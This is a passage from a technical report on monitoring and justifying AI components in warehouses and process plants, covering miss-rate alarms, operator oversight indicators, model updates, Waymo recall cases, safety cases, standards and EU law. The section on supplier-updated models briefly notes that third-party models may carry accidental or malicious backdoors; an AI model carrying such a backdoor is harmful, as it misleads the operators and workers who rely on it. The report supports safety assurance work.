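Setting the alarm at 10 misses in a quarter is a reasonable compromise. A fleet at its miss-rate limit has a 12% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the miss rate doubles, the alarm goes off within two quarters 79% of the time. False alarms are more common when misses occur in clusters. If every cause produces two misses, perhaps because the same worker walks past twice, the chance of a false alarm rises from 3% to 11% a quarter.

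The rule triggers too late for a detector whose miss rate started far below its limit. If the fleet normally has two misses a year, the rate can rise tenfold before it reaches the limit. The team should therefore set a second alarm based on the detector's own record. At two misses a year, three or more in one quarter would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time.

A team can also keep a running score instead of waiting for the end of a quarter. The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, compares how well two miss rates fit the record, here the limit and twice the limit. Each miss adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score, and every 10,000 encounters subtract 1. The score never falls below zero, so a long good period cannot offset a later deterioration.

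If the alarm is set at a running score of 4, a fleet at its limit has a false alarm about once in ten years. A doubled miss rate triggers the alarm after about 84,000 encounters, or 22 weeks, on average. The quarterly rule takes 24 weeks even if the change comes at the start of a quarter. The running score is more useful for sudden failures, because a tenfold increase in the miss rate typically triggers the alarm after about seven misses, in less than two weeks.

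In the 22 weeks it takes to detect a doubling of the miss rate, the fleet has about eight extra misses. That means less than 0.1 extra collisions if the laser scanner still stops the truck in 99 of 100 misses. The delay is much more dangerous if the scanner is also getting worse.

### Misses that nobody records

These probabilities assume that somebody records every miss. If the records are incomplete, the alarm at 10 quickly loses its value:

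| Share of misses recorded | False alarms at the limit | Alarms when the miss rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% of quarters | 54% of quarters |
| 80% | 0.8% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.03% | 3% |

If only half the misses are recorded, a fleet with twice the permitted miss rate appears to be at the limit. A change in reporting can also hide a change in performance. If the miss rate doubles while the share of misses recorded falls from 100% to 50%, a log that showed five misses a quarter will still show five.

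A detector cannot log the people it misses, so a record of misses has to come from another source. In Case A, each truck can log every stop that the scanner triggers while the detector detects nobody. This log captures 99 of 100 misses if the scanner works as assumed, and a reviewer can check the camera recording to confirm that a person was there.

Driver reports provide a second source. Suppose the scanner log contains 15 misses in a year, drivers report eight, and six appear in both. If the two sources are independent, the scanner log contains about six-eighths of all misses, so the estimated total is 15 × 8/6 = 20. The estimate is too low if the same encounters are hard for both drivers and the scanner to detect, for instance in a dark aisle. The two misses absent from the scanner log deserve attention in any case, because a scanner that failed in only 1 of 100 misses would have less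 than a 0.3% chance of failing in two or more of eight.

Audits of random samples can find errors that nobody noticed at the time, but they are inefficient when errors are very rare. If reviewers examine 2,000 of the fleet's 200,000 yearly encounters and the miss rate is at the limit, they will find 0.2 misses on average. If they find one unrecorded miss, the best estimate is 100 unrecorded misses in the year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 560.

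Random audits work much better in Case B. If experts check 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations each quarter, an adviser that is wrong 1 time in 200 will average five errors per sample. The alarm at 10 then performs just as it does for the fleet. The experts have to sample from all recommendations, including those that operators rejected, and judge them without seeing the operator's decision.

Monitoring can be slow, because some advice proves right or wrong only days later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists late, costly or missing labels among the main barriers to monitoring. Its findings, drawn from 87 papers and three workshops, mostly concern generative AI. Labels are just as hard to obtain in a control room, because when an operator rejects a recommendation, nobody sees what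 would have happened if the operator had followed it.

### Near misses and safety performance indicators

A fleet at its limit has one collision every five years, so collisions are far too rare to give a timely warning. Near misses, such as when the scanner triggers a stop just in front of a worker, occur about a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest early warning and near-miss detection for systems whose failure would be intolerable, so that people can intervene before the situation becomes critical.

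Reports from people add details that sensors do not capture, such as a worker jumping aside, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents happen. A participant in one of the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. Drivers may report less if they fear blame, so a safety manager should worry if reports fall after a disciplinary case.

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular assumption in the safety argument, with a threshold beyond which the team has to reconsider that assumption. The average speed of deliveries is a performance figure, but no safety claim depends on it. For Case A, a team could choose these indicators:

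| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold for review |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter per truck-hour | Logged encounters per truck-hour | 1.2 over a quarter |
| At most 20 misses a year | Recorded misses | 10 in a quarter |
| Scanner fails in 1 of 100 misses | Misses that the scanner did not stop | 2 in a year |
| 1% of people crouch | Crouching people in 1,000 sampled encounters | 20 |
| 3.6 encounters a year outside the ODD | Encounters with fog or other excluded conditions | 4 in a quarter |

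The indicators also help to find the cause of an alarm. If encounters double, misses double too, even though the detector is as good as before. If three of ten misses come from the same truck, a technician should inspect its camera before anyone attributes the misses to the shared model, because such a cluster would occur only about 4% of the time if all 50 trucks had equal risk.

A daily reference test can reveal ageing sensors sooner. At the start of its shift, each truck could drive past a dummy at a fixed point and record the detector's score. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on one truck and stays the same on the others, that truck's camera is probably dirty or damaged. The dummy provides a labelled input and costs almost nothing, but it tests only one posture in one place.

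### Indicators for human oversight

Operators' behaviour also changes after a test. Adelard warns that when drift has made a component less reliable, operators may keep trusting it because of its earlier performance. A plant therefore needs to monitor how often its operators catch the adviser's errors, as well as the adviser's error rate.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, is easy to record and hard to interpret. In the earlier test, the day shift in Case B caught 80% of the adviser's errors and rejected 10% of its correct recommendations. Suppose its override rate later falls by half. The table compares two possible reasons, assuming 20,000 recommendations in each case:

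| | Before | Better adviser | Less critical operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's errors | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Override rate | 10.4% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Errors accepted | 20 | 10 | 32 |

The override rates in the last two columns are almost identical, but the less critical operators accept three times as many errors. A lower error rate alone would hardly have changed the override rate, since nearly all rejected recommendations are correct. If the adviser made 50 errors and operators behaved as before, they would still reject 10.2% of its recommendations. In the "better adviser" column, the adviser's correct advice is also easier to recognise.

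To tell the two explanations apart, the plant needs expert audits, which show whether the adviser makes fewer errors, and seeded errors, which show whether operators still catch them. The plant needs about 80 seeded errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 68%. With 20 operators and one seeded error each per month, that takes four months.

Response times can be an earlier sign that operators have stopped checking recommendations properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes and operators start to confirm most recommendations within one, they can't be doing the full check. A moderate fall may only mean that they have gained experience. The plant should look at the shortest times as well as the average, because a few careful operators can raise the average enough to hide others who confirm everything immediately.

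Staffing and workload affect the catch rate before test results show it. A useful indicator is the share of hours in which the operators on duty received more recommendations than they had time to check. The plant should report this share separately for start-up and night shifts, and count the operators present rather than those on the roster.

Skill loss is harder to notice because it does not show while the adviser works well. Adelard mentions that overreliance can lead a plant to automate a task without good reason and its operators to lose their skills. A plant can measure skill loss by having operators diagnose recorded faults without the adviser every few months and comparing the results with those from before the adviser was introduced. Asking operators how well they understand the plant is not enough, because self-ratings in the formaldehyde-plant experiment did not reveal the AI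 group's poorer understanding.

Rao and colleagues found that human factors made up a larger share of the comments in their workshops than of the published literature, which they say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants asked, for example, how to document the ways users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. A plant that collects these indicators will therefore have few published figures for comparison, and its own record from the first months of use is probably the best baseline.

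### Comparing an old model with its replacement

When monitoring reveals a problem, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model. The team then has to repeat all the tests. If the tests reveal new errors, the team may also have to repeat the hazard analysis, according to Adelard.

An average can hide these new errors. Suppose the team in Case A replays a year's 200,000 recorded encounters with the old detector and its replacement:

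| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the person | 199,973 | 7 |
| Old detector misses the person | 15 | 5 |

The old detector missed 20 people and the new one misses 12, a reduction of 40%. But the old detector found seven of those 12. If six of the seven were pushing trolleys, the retraining has probably created a blind spot, and workers who push trolleys are now at greater risk.

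The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because only the 22 encounters on which the detectors disagree help show which is better. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time.

A team that keeps only the recordings of past misses cannot find these regressions. Replaying the 20 old misses would show 15 repairs and no new failures, because the seven new failures are among the encounters that previously went well. The team needs a large set of ordinary encounters that the developers have not used, as in the original test.

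### Releasing a new version

The team can interpret a later result only if it knows exactly which system produced it. Configuration control means recording every version of every part and allowing only approved changes. The IET applies it to software, hardware, data, algorithm development, operating systems, third-party and open-source code, and AI tools. Adelard adds the training process and the test data. In Case A, each log entry should include the model version, the camera software version and the braking threshold. Otherwise, if an engineer lowers the threshold on ten trucks, the team may mistake the effect for an improvement in the model.

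Changes outside the AI component, such as a new camera lens, matter too, and Adelard expects the operator to decide in advance how to identify them. In Case A, whoever orders new shelving therefore has to inform the safety team first.

Shadow running lets a team test a new version without relying on it. The new detector processes the same camera images as the old one, but only the old one can trigger the brakes. If the whole fleet takes part, the team gets 50,000 paired results a quarter and needs to review only those where the detectors disagree. The team will not notice people whom both detectors miss unless they appear in the scanner log.

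Shadow running also can't show how people react to the new system. If the new detector makes the trucks brake earlier, workers may adapt by walking closer to them. In Case B, operators don't see the adviser's recommendations during shadow running, so the trial can show whether the recommendations are correct but not whether operators would catch the wrong ones.

In a staged release, the new version first controls a few trucks. Five trucks together have 5,000 encounters a quarter, in which a detector at the miss-rate limit would miss an average of 0.5 people. If three misses trigger an alarm, the team would have an 87% chance of catching a detector with ten times the allowed miss rate, but only an 8% chance of catching one with twice the allowed rate. A staged release therefore protects against large faults and limits how many people they endanger, but it cannot replace the test before release.

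Rollback, a return to the previous version, is the quickest remedy if the new version fails. The team has to keep the old model and its settings, practise the switch, and measure how long it takes to reach every truck. It also has to check whether the old version still suits the site. If the warehouse introduced the new detector because of a new layout, rollback restores a detector that nobody has tested in that layout. Slower driving or closed aisles may then be safer until engineers have corrected the new version.

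### Models that an outside supplier updates

A plant that gets its adviser from a cloud provider may not control when the model changes. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to check new features before use. Adelard notes that third-party models often come without a clear record of their training data or code, and may contain accidental or malicious backdoors that make the model behave wrongly in particular circumstances.

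The safest arrangement is a copy of the model that runs on the plant's own computer and changes only when the plant decides. If this is impossible, the contract should fix the version, require notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough to test the new one completely. Providers usually withdraw even fixed versions eventually, so the plant needs a fallback.

The plant can check for unannounced changes by sending the model the same recorded plant states every day and comparing its answers. If an update alters 3% of recommendations, a set of 200 states will almost certainly include at least one of them. If it alters 0.5%, the chance is 63%. The comparison has to allow for normal variation between runs. A changed answer is a reason to ask the supplier and repeat the tests, not proof that the new model is worse.

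### Learning during operation

Some systems update themselves from data they encounter in use. Adelard acknowledges the advantages of adapting to slow changes and to feedback from operators. However, the safety argument would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard would allow continuous learning only where the plant can tolerate any behaviour the component might develop, for example because fixed limits make every output safe.

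Testing is also too slow for a detector that updates itself every week. The fleet needs eight weeks to collect the 30,000 encounters required for a test with no misses. By then, the detector would have gone through eight versions, and the result would not apply to the one in use.

Learning from operators' decisions can also reinforce errors. The day shift in Case B accepts 20 of the adviser's 100 errors, so the adviser would learn to repeat them. Of the 2,070 recommendations the shift rejects, 1,990 are correct, so an adviser that treated each rejection as evidence of a mistake would be wrong 96% of the time.

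A frozen model's error rate still changes as the site does, as supporters of continuous learning can point out. But when a frozen model starts to make more errors, the team knows that something around it has changed. If the model has changed as well, the cause is much harder to find. Developers can get most of the benefit of continuous learning without this problem by collecting the operating data, retraining the model separately and releasing it only after it has passed its tests.

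### Evidence from service in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be little detailed public evidence of how AI components in factories, warehouses and process plants degrade or fail in service, but this does not show that failures are rare. Rao and colleagues describe weak incentives to report incidents, proprietary data, and incident databases with different criteria. One workshop participant also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which a needless stop in a private warehouse will not attract.

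NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a recent example in Waymo's driverless taxis. Vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The fault appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. This change interacted with a long-standing function for avoiding obstruction of buses and other priority vehicles, so an analysis confined to the changed part could easily have missed the fault.

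Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. There were no collisions, but police issued 12 citations. The first event did not lead to a citation, so a count based on citations would have started too late.

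According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Installation took until November 17, so some of these vehicles may still have had the old version. The district's complaint is a good reason to seek reports from people outside the operating company.

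Official recall dates do not reliably show when a problem arose. For an earlier case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists nine additional collisions with certain types of barriers between February and December 2024. Waymo had updated all affected vehicles by 26 December 2024 but did not decide on the recall until May 2025. Another operator that relied on recall notices would have learned of the fault at least four months after Waymo corrected it.

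NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes a later incident in Austin that involved human oversight. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

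The investigation has not yet established why the assistant gave the wrong answer. If Waymo had monitored only the software's decision to stop and ask for help, it would have counted this encounter as a success. A plant that refers uncertain cases to operators should therefore record the final action and its outcome, along with what the operators could see and how long they took to answer.

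## Safety cases, standards and law

Whoever approves the trucks in Case A has to judge them on a hazard analysis, several test reports, a scanner specification and a monitoring plan, each of which supports only part of the decision. A safety case connects these documents in one argument that the trucks are acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and laws affect what the argument must cover and who has to check it.

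### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 people". Evidence is a record that supports the claim, such as a test of 29,956 encounters without a miss. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is good enough. In this example, it must include reasons to believe that the people in the test resemble those the trucks will meet next year. This step is easy to leave out because a good test result looks conclusive without it.

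A doubt, which safety engineers also call a defeater, is a reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence is genuine. For example, "The test ran from May to July, so it contains no low winter sun." The team can collect winter recordings, or accept the doubt and record who accepted it. Someone outside the team should also look for doubts, because the people who built the detector have an interest in finishing.

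General principles for AI must also be made specific before anyone can check them. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, finds many published lists of principles but very little discussion of how to apply them to a real system. It proposes turning each principle into claims and sub-claims and identifying the evidence for each. In Case B, "human oversight" could become "operators reject at least 80% of wrong recommendations within 20 minutes", which the plant can test. Adelard also warns that principles can conflict. For example, detailed camera logs make the trucks' decisions easier to trace but intrude on the workers' privacy.

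### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning components, provides a template for this part of a safety case. It has six stages, and the team produces part of the argument and its evidence in each one.

The team first defines the component's role, its surroundings and the system safety requirements it must help meet. It then translates those into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate and the lighting in which that rate must hold. The next stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The team keeps development, internal test and verification data separate.

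During model learning, the team records which designs it tried and why it chose the final one. In verification, the team checks the finished model against its requirements using data held back for this purpose. In the deployment stage, the team integrates the model with the cameras and brakes. It then shows that the requirements still hold and that the system can cope when the model is wrong. Problems at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

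AMLAS starts from safety requirements already derived for the whole system. If the hazard analysis for Case A overlooked reversing trucks, a team could complete all six stages for the forward camera and still have unsafe trucks. A team could also fill every box in a template with weak evidence. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on trial discussions with industry, refers to AMLAS. However, ONR expects that each application will, for now, need its own evidence framework, proportionate to the AI's role and its contribution to risk.

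### A safety case for the warehouse trucks

The top claim for Case A is that missed people lead to at most 10⁻⁶ collisions per truck-hour. It rests on five further claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most one encounter per truck-hour | Truck logs | A new layout may bring more people into the aisles |
| The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 people, including those outside the ODD | Independent test on unused recordings, count of foggy encounters | Few of the people tested were crouching |
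| The scanner stops the truck in 99 of 100 detector misses (**weakest link**) | Staged encounters with dust, glare and dark clothing | Both may fail for a reason nobody staged |
| The truck stops in time once either safeguard triggers the brakes | Brake tests with full loads and wet floors | Brakes and tyres wear |
| The first four claims stay true in service | Safety indicators, control of changes | Nobody may notice some of the misses |

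The claim about the scanner is the weakest because direct evidence for it would take 15 years to collect, and staged encounters cover only the causes the team has thought of.

The team could reduce its dependence on this claim by assuming that the scanner fails in 1 of 20 misses. The detector's limit would then fall from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the fleet would need nine months instead of eight weeks to complete the miss-free test. The longer test is probably a good trade-off, because the team knows how to test the detector.

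Combining claims also lowers confidence. Suppose the team has shown the encounter rate, the detector's miss rate and the scanner's failure share, each at 95% confidence. Its confidence that all three hold may be only 85%. For 95% overall, the simplest method is to require 98.3% for each, which raises the detector test from about 30,000 encounters to 41,000. A safety case should therefore make clear whether "95% confidence" applies to each claim or to the whole argument.

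### Developing an industrial person detector

Published accounts of such a development are rare, so the one from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich is useful. Kurzidem and colleagues wanted a robot arm to stop for people but keep working when an automated vehicle drove past. They found that machinery standards set the same requirements for AI as for conventional software but offer little guidance on how to meet them. They therefore followed the five lifecycle activities in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

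*Safety requirements.* The team derived a requirement that the rate of missed people within the ODD be "sufficiently low". It used Performance Level b to set the limit, a grade in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 that allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour.

Three ceiling cameras recorded colour and depth from different angles in a laboratory set up like a production hall. The researchers looked for scenes in which common detectors perform poorly, labelled them, and recorded more whenever they found a new difficulty.

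The architecture combined a neural object detector with conventional motion-detection software, which was meant as a fallback when the network failed to recognise a person.

The detector missed 1,897 (about 25%) of the 7,532 people labelled in the 2,520 test frames. Many of the frames were deliberately difficult, so this miss rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

The researchers sorted the dangerous misses into three groups. In the first, people were hidden behind something, such as a box they were carrying, and the cameras' different angles address this. In the second, people were in unusual poses, such as tying a shoe, and the motion detector addresses this. In the third, people wore something unexpected, such as a fire-protection suit, and the researchers suggest more varied training images.

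Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that nine consecutive frames are enough to get from 25% to the limit, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They state that this holds only if the frames are statistically independent and the detector has no systematic errors. Their list of difficult cases shows that the detector does have systematic errors, so if it misses a person in one frame, it may well miss them in all nine.

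The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. Even with independent frames, ten people an hour coming within reach of the arm would bring the rate to 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, four times the limit. At an assumed ten frames a second, nine frames also take 0.9 seconds, during which a hand moving at the ODD's limit of 2 metres a second could travel 1.8 metres.

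The network can miss a worker who crouches to tie a shoe, and the fallback motion detector may miss the worker too, because someone in that pose hardly moves. If motion alone stops the arm, passing vehicles will also stop it, which the design was supposed to avoid. A later round of development would have to test for both problems.

The paper describes a first pass through the lifecycle, not a finished safety case, and does not cover monitoring after deployment. Its practical lessons are still convincing. The researchers warn that mean average precision, a common overall score for object detectors, can hide dangerous errors. They also recommend supplementing the miss rate with other requirements, such as a limit of 0.01% on new errors caused by adding a very small amount of noise to clear images. Much of the work was manual, including inspecting individual frames to find out why the detector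 had failed.

### Three routes to justification

Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone, so it expects the safety case to cover the whole system. It describes three claims that such a case can include about a hazard.

*The system tolerates the failure.* No wrong output causes a hazard. Plants can make this claim for an AI that searches maintenance records for trends, or for one whose settings stay within limits that are always safe. Adelard still wants proof that the AI cannot influence safety functions indirectly, for instance through an operator who relies on its diagnosis.

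*Something else catches the failure.* The AI could cause harm, but a monitor, another safeguard or a person prevents it. Cases A and B both rely mainly on this claim, with the scanner catching failures in Case A and the operator catching them in Case B. The claim is only as strong as the chance of detecting the failure. In its route map, Adelard grades AI failures by their effect on safety functions and by how easily monitors or people can detect them. Wrong but plausible output counts as undetectable, which raises the grade from low to medium for a minor effect and from medium to high for a significant one. An AI that only advises operators may therefore carry a high risk if it can mislead them about critical decisions.

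*The benefit outweighs the risk.* Some failures will cause harm, but the AI removes greater risks. A robot that sorts radioactive waste may occasionally drop a container, but it keeps people away from the radiation. If workers have to go in to retrieve the robot whenever it fails, much of the benefit is lost. Adelard doubts that a justification can succeed when recovering from a failure is far more dangerous than the original task.

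British law requires this comparison to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so an improvement on current practice is not enough. Suppose drivers without assistance hit two people a year, and the AI trucks would hit one every five years. If the same trucks would hit one every ten years when using only the scanner and driving more slowly, at little extra cost, the company should choose that option. It cannot use higher throughput to justify an intolerable risk.

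A system may need all three claims, each for a different hazard. For Case A, a company could argue that needless stops on level floors are tolerable, that the scanner catches most misses, and that the remaining collisions are fewer than with any practicable alternative.

### Production excellence and independent checks

British nuclear regulation has a long-established procedure for safety systems that depend on software. Guidance from ONR divides the justification into two "legs".

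Production excellence means the supplier developed the system well, from specification to commissioning. The supplier has to follow current standards, run a quality management system, test every function and have people who did not design the system check the results. Independent confidence-building measures are an examination of the finished product by a team with no ties to the supplier. That team also reviews the development process and the supplier's tests, preferably with methods different from the supplier's.

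A strong result on one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the company has to correct them, re-examine the development process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

ONR also limits the reliability that a company may claim. Without a robust justification, the claim should be no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands. The best justifiable claim for any single computer-based safety system is currently 1 failure in 10,000 demands. ONR normally wants 95% to 99% confidence in such figures.

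The detector in Case A needs a miss probability of 10⁻⁴, the lowest that ONR would accept for conventional software, and Adelard considers it infeasible for AI to match conventional software at present. If the company could claim only 3 × 10⁻¹ for the detector, the calculation would give 600 collisions a year across the fleet, even if the scanner worked as assumed. A warehouse is not a nuclear site, but a regulator used to these limits would probably ask for a better scanner before accepting the detector's test results.

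Of the two legs, AI fits independent testing much better than production excellence. For ONR, production excellence includes an unambiguous and comprehensive specification from the earliest stages, which a trained network lacks. A separate team can measure a network's miss rate without knowing how the network works, and ONR highly recommends statistical testing. But a case that relies almost entirely on such tests is weak on production excellence. Adelard's route map therefore lists the fit between AI and this procedure among the matters a future framework has to settle.

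### Trials with the nuclear industry

In ONR's 2026 sandbox project, regulators and nuclear companies discussed using image-recognition AI to inspect welds and to sort radioactive waste. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position.

In the weld example, the AI sorts X-ray images into "cleared" and "with unacceptable defect". A qualified radiographer reviews every image with a reported defect but checks the cleared ones only periodically. The radiographer's review therefore mostly catches false alarms, while the dangerous errors, missed defects, are among the cleared images. If the radiographer sampled 5% of the cleared images, 95% of the defects the AI missed would go unreviewed. The safety case would need either a low, measured miss rate for the AI or another inspection that finds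 those defects.

ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation and wants a proportionate way to assess the impact of each one, but Adelard expects almost any change to the model to require complete revalidation. The positions are compatible if companies revalidate completely after retraining the model but make only a limited check after a change such as replacing a control-room display.

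Participants in an international project on detecting anomalies in reactor data concluded that being able to explain an AI's output is not enough on its own for uses with high safety implications, according to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They still regard defence in depth, meaning several successive layers of protection, as the foundation.

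### What the standards require

The software tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 list development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) and advise against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers programs that repair themselves, so it does not settle whether a system may use a trained network to recognise people.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, divides the uses of AI into usage levels:

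- *A1 and A2*: the AI is part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible (A1) or without them (A2).
- *B1 and B2*: engineers use the AI to develop safety-related systems, again with or without automatic decisions.
- *C*: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- *D*: the AI is sufficiently separate to have no effect on safety.

The detector in Case A is at level A1. The adviser in Case B is at level C if a conventional shutdown system provides the safety function.

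The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to reduce risk enough, and engineers can identify them. For Class III, no such set of methods is known. The class of the person detector is debatable. Kurzidem and colleagues work as if repeated development and extra safeguards can reduce the risk enough, which corresponds to Class II. Adelard's view of AI components on their own is closer to Class III. Nobody can certify a product to TR 5469, because a technical report contains no requirements.

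The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is intended to fill that gap, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The vote on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft, and the text may still change considerably. In the same month, Kurzidem and colleagues called the series the most promising upcoming standard but said it was not yet usable.

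| Document | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety lifecycle, integrity levels, development techniques | Published, current edition 2010 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Classification of AI uses and technologies | Published 2024, no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety lifecycle for AI in road vehicles | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for organisations that use AI | Published 2023 |
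| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 and 2 | Requirements and guidance for AI in functional safety | In development in April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Part 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, vote closed April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight under the EU's AI Act | Draft |

ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers methods for verifying and validating AI systems. It could help a team choose between tests, simulation and formal proof, but not decide how much risk is tolerable. Buyers should check the current stage of this document or any of the drafts in ISO's or CEN's catalogue before citing it in a contract.

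An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company manages its AI projects in an orderly way, but it is not evidence of any detector's miss rate. Adelard's route map concludes that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing systems in use, so companies will have to justify their choice of methods themselves for some time.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles correspond closely to the evidence a safety case needs.

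Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and reject an output or stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An advisory system with clear displays and a stop button could have every feature the article lists while its operators still miss half of its errors.

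Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. For a person detector, the buyer should check whether the figure is per image or per encounter.

Article 72 requires the developer to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale. In Case A, these data could include the scanner stops that reveal people the system missed. Most of these data come from the warehouse, so the developer needs its cooperation.

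A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under certain EU product laws, or because it has a use that the Act lists, such as certain functions in critical infrastructure. The amended definition of a safety component, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people or property. Systems used solely for convenience or performance optimisation are exempt, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

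A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules just by selling the adviser in Case B as an optimisation tool. The dispute would be about whether the adviser's failure endangers anyone when an operator and a shutdown system could still prevent an accident.

### The dispute over machinery

Until 2026, the Act applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including industrial trucks, alongside the machinery rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, only the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 generally apply to Section B products, which leaves out Articles 14, 15 and 72. Instead, the European Commission is to add AI requirements to the machinery rules through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under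 powers granted by the legislators. These acts are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027. As adopted, it requires an independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space and record data about safety-related decisions. It is unclear how well this wording fits Case A. The detector learned its behaviour from data, but a frozen model no longer evolves, so a manufacturer might argue that the independent assessment is unnecessary. That would be a poor result, because freezing the model does not reduce the errors it already makes.

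Industry argues for the move on the grounds that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. Without it, a truck maker would have to satisfy two overlapping laws about one hazard, each with its own requirements and documents. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) partly support this argument. They state that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, and they list reducing duplication as an aim.

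The argument that machinery faced duplicate rules is stronger for requirements than for assessment. Manufacturers of products that remain in Section A follow the product law's assessment procedure, which includes the AI requirements. The new regulation also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements for those products where the product law gives equal or better protection. Legislators could therefore have dealt with much of the duplication without moving machinery out of Section A.

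Trade unions object that the move leaves a gap in workers' protection. The new start dates for high-risk duties explain only part of that gap. They are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products, so machinery would have been free of these duties until then even in Section A. After that, workers' protection depends on whether the delegated acts arrive on time and match the articles they replace.

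The unions have the better case on employers' duties, where the gap is clearer. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers, importers and distributors, so delegated acts under it may not be able to replace these duties. General workplace-safety law still obliges employers to assess the risks of new trucks, but it does not specifically require them to show that overseers can catch AI errors.

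### Critical infrastructure

The change for machinery does not affect AI that the Act classes as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, which include serving as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Articles 14, 15, 26 and 72 will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027.

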